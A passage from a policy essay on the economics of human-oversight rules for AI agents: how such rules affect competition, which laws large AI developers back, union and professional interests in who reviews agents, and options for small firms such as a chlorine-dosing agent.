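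Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They attribute the exit of about a third of available apps to the GDPR, and find that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using a model of the market, they estimate that in the long run the law reduces app use by about a third, and consumers' benefit from apps, excluding any gain in privacy, by about the same amount. NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations* reports that the number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%. It adds that apps became less intrusive, so some of the lost apps may have depended on practices the law was meant to stop.

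These results suggest that broad duties can reduce the number of small software firms, but the effect of human oversight duties may differ in size. The GDPR applied to almost every app and website with European users, while the AI Act's oversight duties cover only high-risk systems. The GDPR also restricted the use of personal data, which many apps relied on for income. An oversight duty doesn't remove that income, but it adds a labor cost that grows with use.

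The vendor study is more relevant to a supermarket choosing a recruitment agent. Johnson and colleagues suggest that large vendors have more resources for compliance, and that websites may prefer them because their products are better. The supermarket might also choose a large provider because it expects better documentation. Exempting small providers could then hurt them, because the supermarket would still have its own duties and want the documents that exempt providers don't have to write.

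The effects of such rules are also hard to measure. Goldberg explains in *Balancing act* that a fall in recorded web traffic after the GDPR may partly reflect sites recording fewer of their visits. An oversight law could instead raise the number of recorded errors, because firms that start keeping logs will discover errors they used to miss.

### Which rules large companies support

OpenAI's recent positions fit the theory poorly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for mandatory national rules that apply to a "handful of well-resourced laboratories" and not to startups. He also endorsed California's two audit bills, SB 813 and AB 1405. He acknowledged that OpenAI was supporting some bills it had not endorsed before, and said the reason was a recent jump in AI capabilities. The attack on Hugging Face two months earlier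 may also have contributed. In August 2025, Lehane had urged California's governor not to drive startups out of the state with regulation, according to *Anthropic Backs California’s AI Safety Bill SB 53, Breaking with Tech Opposition*.

OpenAI also supports parts of the FRONTIER Act, the first time it has backed a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The bill's strictest tier covers developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, the blogger amuse writes in *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*. A startup wouldn't have to pay for the assessments in that tier. But amuse worries that there will be too few licensed assessors, so a growing rival that reached the threshold might wait months for one while established developers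 already had theirs.

California's audit laws are an even weaker way to raise rivals' costs, because they don't require anyone to buy an audit (Mondaq, *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*). A small firm would be at a disadvantage only if customers or courts came to expect an audit. Legal protection is a simpler motive for supporting the laws. The first version of SB 813 offered immunity from civil claims over certified models (California Senate Judiciary Committee, 2025), and an audit can still help a defendant under the final law. Not all established companies wanted the laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because it feared that California's standards would conflict with national and international ones (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

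Large developers also disagree with each other. Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53, an earlier California law that makes leading developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Labor groups also supported the bill, while three business and technology associations opposed it unless it was amended (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). In 2026 Anthropic disagreed with other large companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make big developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

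A company may also support a mild national rule to get rid of stricter state ones. Anthropic faced this suspicion in October, when the press obtained its draft of a federal bill. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) describes the company as on the defensive. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Zvi quotes Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, as saying that Congress should override state safety laws only narrowly and in return for a very strong federal standard. Zvi replies that the draft's standard wasn't strong enough. He is objecting that Anthropic asked for too little regulation, which isn't what a company would do if it were trying to raise its rivals' costs.

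None of these measures requires a person to approve an agent's actions. The developers have mostly supported audits and disclosure, whose costs are largely fixed, while Anthropic considers it too early to mandate specific forms of oversight. A developer would take these positions if it wanted to protect its profits, but also if it sincerely doubted that having people approve individual actions works.

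The National Taxpayers Union notes that numerous railroads challenged the two-person crew minimum in court. The rule, whose cost grows with every train, made it harder for the largest railroads to cut crews than for smaller ones, and it didn't apply to trucking companies, which compete with railroads for freight. Large railroads therefore had little to gain from it.

### Unions and licensed professions

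Workers can also use a rule to protect their position. The California Federation of Labor Unions sponsored SB 947, which requires a person to corroborate some automated dismissals, and the California Chamber of Commerce led the opposition, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The Chamber reasonably objected to "undefined standards" such as "primarily". However, SB 947 creates few jobs for union members, since managers will usually do the corroborating. It mainly protects workers from unfair dismissal, and it also bans retaliation against employees who use their rights under it (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*). The train crew rule benefits unions more directly because it preserves their members' jobs.

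Unions and large employers sometimes gain from the same rule. Salop and Scheffman cite a coal-mining case in which an industry-wide wage contract raised costs more for small, labor-intensive firms than for large ones with more machinery. Mandatory review of agents would instead add labor costs to firms that have automated, helping competitors that still do the work by hand.

How much an oversight rule helps large firms depends on who is allowed to review the agent's work. Suppose a traditional bookkeeper processes an invoice for €3, an agent does it for €0.50, and a rule requires three minutes of review for each invoice the agent handles.

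| Method | Cost per invoice |
| --- | --- |
| Traditional bookkeeper | €3.00 |
| Agent without review | €0.50 |
| Agent with a clerk at €25 an hour | €1.75 |
| Agent with a licensed accountant at €75 an hour | €4.25 |

The agent is still cheaper than the bookkeeper if a clerk may review its work, but not if the law requires an accountant to do it. A profession that helps write such a rule has an interest in reserving the review for its own members, much as Utah's medical licensing board may have had an interest in letting only doctors prescribe.

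Professional skill may still be worth paying for. Under the sample rule for invoice agents, a clerk spends three hours a week reviewing 60 actions. An accountant would cost €150 more a week. If 1% of the actions are wrong and the accountant catches 70% of errors instead of 60%, each additional error caught costs €2,500. Legislators could test clerks and accountants on the same planted errors before deciding who may review an agent's work.

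### Helping small firms without exempting dangerous agents

Suppose a six-person company with $2 million in revenue sells an agent that sets the chlorine dose at 40 small waterworks. A bad dose could poison a town, but the $500,000 compliance cost would take a quarter of the company's revenue.

A size threshold would exempt the company from this cost but leave the towns unprotected. California's governor gave a related reason for vetoing an AI safety bill in 2024. According to Xinhua, he objected that the bill based strict standards on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk environment. Thresholds can also discourage growth. If the $500,000 duty begins at $5 million in revenue and firms earn a 10% margin, a firm with $4.9 million in revenue would have to grow to $9.9 million to match its current profit.

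Lower fines for small firms can weaken a rule in a similar way. According to State of AI, the AI Act caps fines for breaches of many provider and deployer duties at €15 million or 3% of revenue, with small firms facing the lower of the two. For a firm with €5 million in revenue, the cap is €150,000. Standard Intelligence puts a small firm's continuing compliance costs at €155,000 a year, so a fine might not deter the firm even if inspectors were certain to catch the breach. The threat of having to withdraw its product would probably matter more.

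Shared compliance tools, such as common templates and logging software, reduce the fixed cost without removing the duty. An unofficial estimate posted on Futurium, an EU discussion platform, puts the assumed saving from reusable tools at 120 to 240 staff hours a year for each affected small or medium-sized firm. At the post's labor cost of €33.30 an hour, the saving is about €4,000 to €8,000, or at most about 5% of Standard Intelligence's yearly figure. Standard templates also suit common products best. The chlorine agent would need its own analysis of what could go wrong, and the waterworks would still need someone to check its doses.

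Public testing could save the company more. A government laboratory could test the agent for free and check whether operators notice a dangerous dose on its approval screen. But the results might no longer apply after an update, and a test can't ensure that each waterworks keeps a trained operator on duty. If the laboratory had a waiting list, it should test the most dangerous agents first, even if larger companies had applied earlier with less dangerous ones.

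Staged duties give young companies more time to comply. The EU has already postponed its high-risk duties, and SoftwareSeni's *What EU AI Act Compliance Actually Costs an SMB* (2026) describes a November 2025 proposal to extend concessions for small firms to companies with fewer than 750 employees. Extra time helps with paperwork, but an agent that controls chlorine doses could cause a disaster in its first week. Staging what the agent may do would be safer. It could at first recommend doses for an operator to approve, and later make small changes on its own if its record was good.

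A government could also keep the full duty and pay part of the fixed cost. If it paid 80%, the company would owe $100,000, or 5% of its revenue, and helping 100 similar companies would cost taxpayers $40 million a year. A company that still couldn't afford to comply could sell software that recommends doses but doesn't control the pumps.
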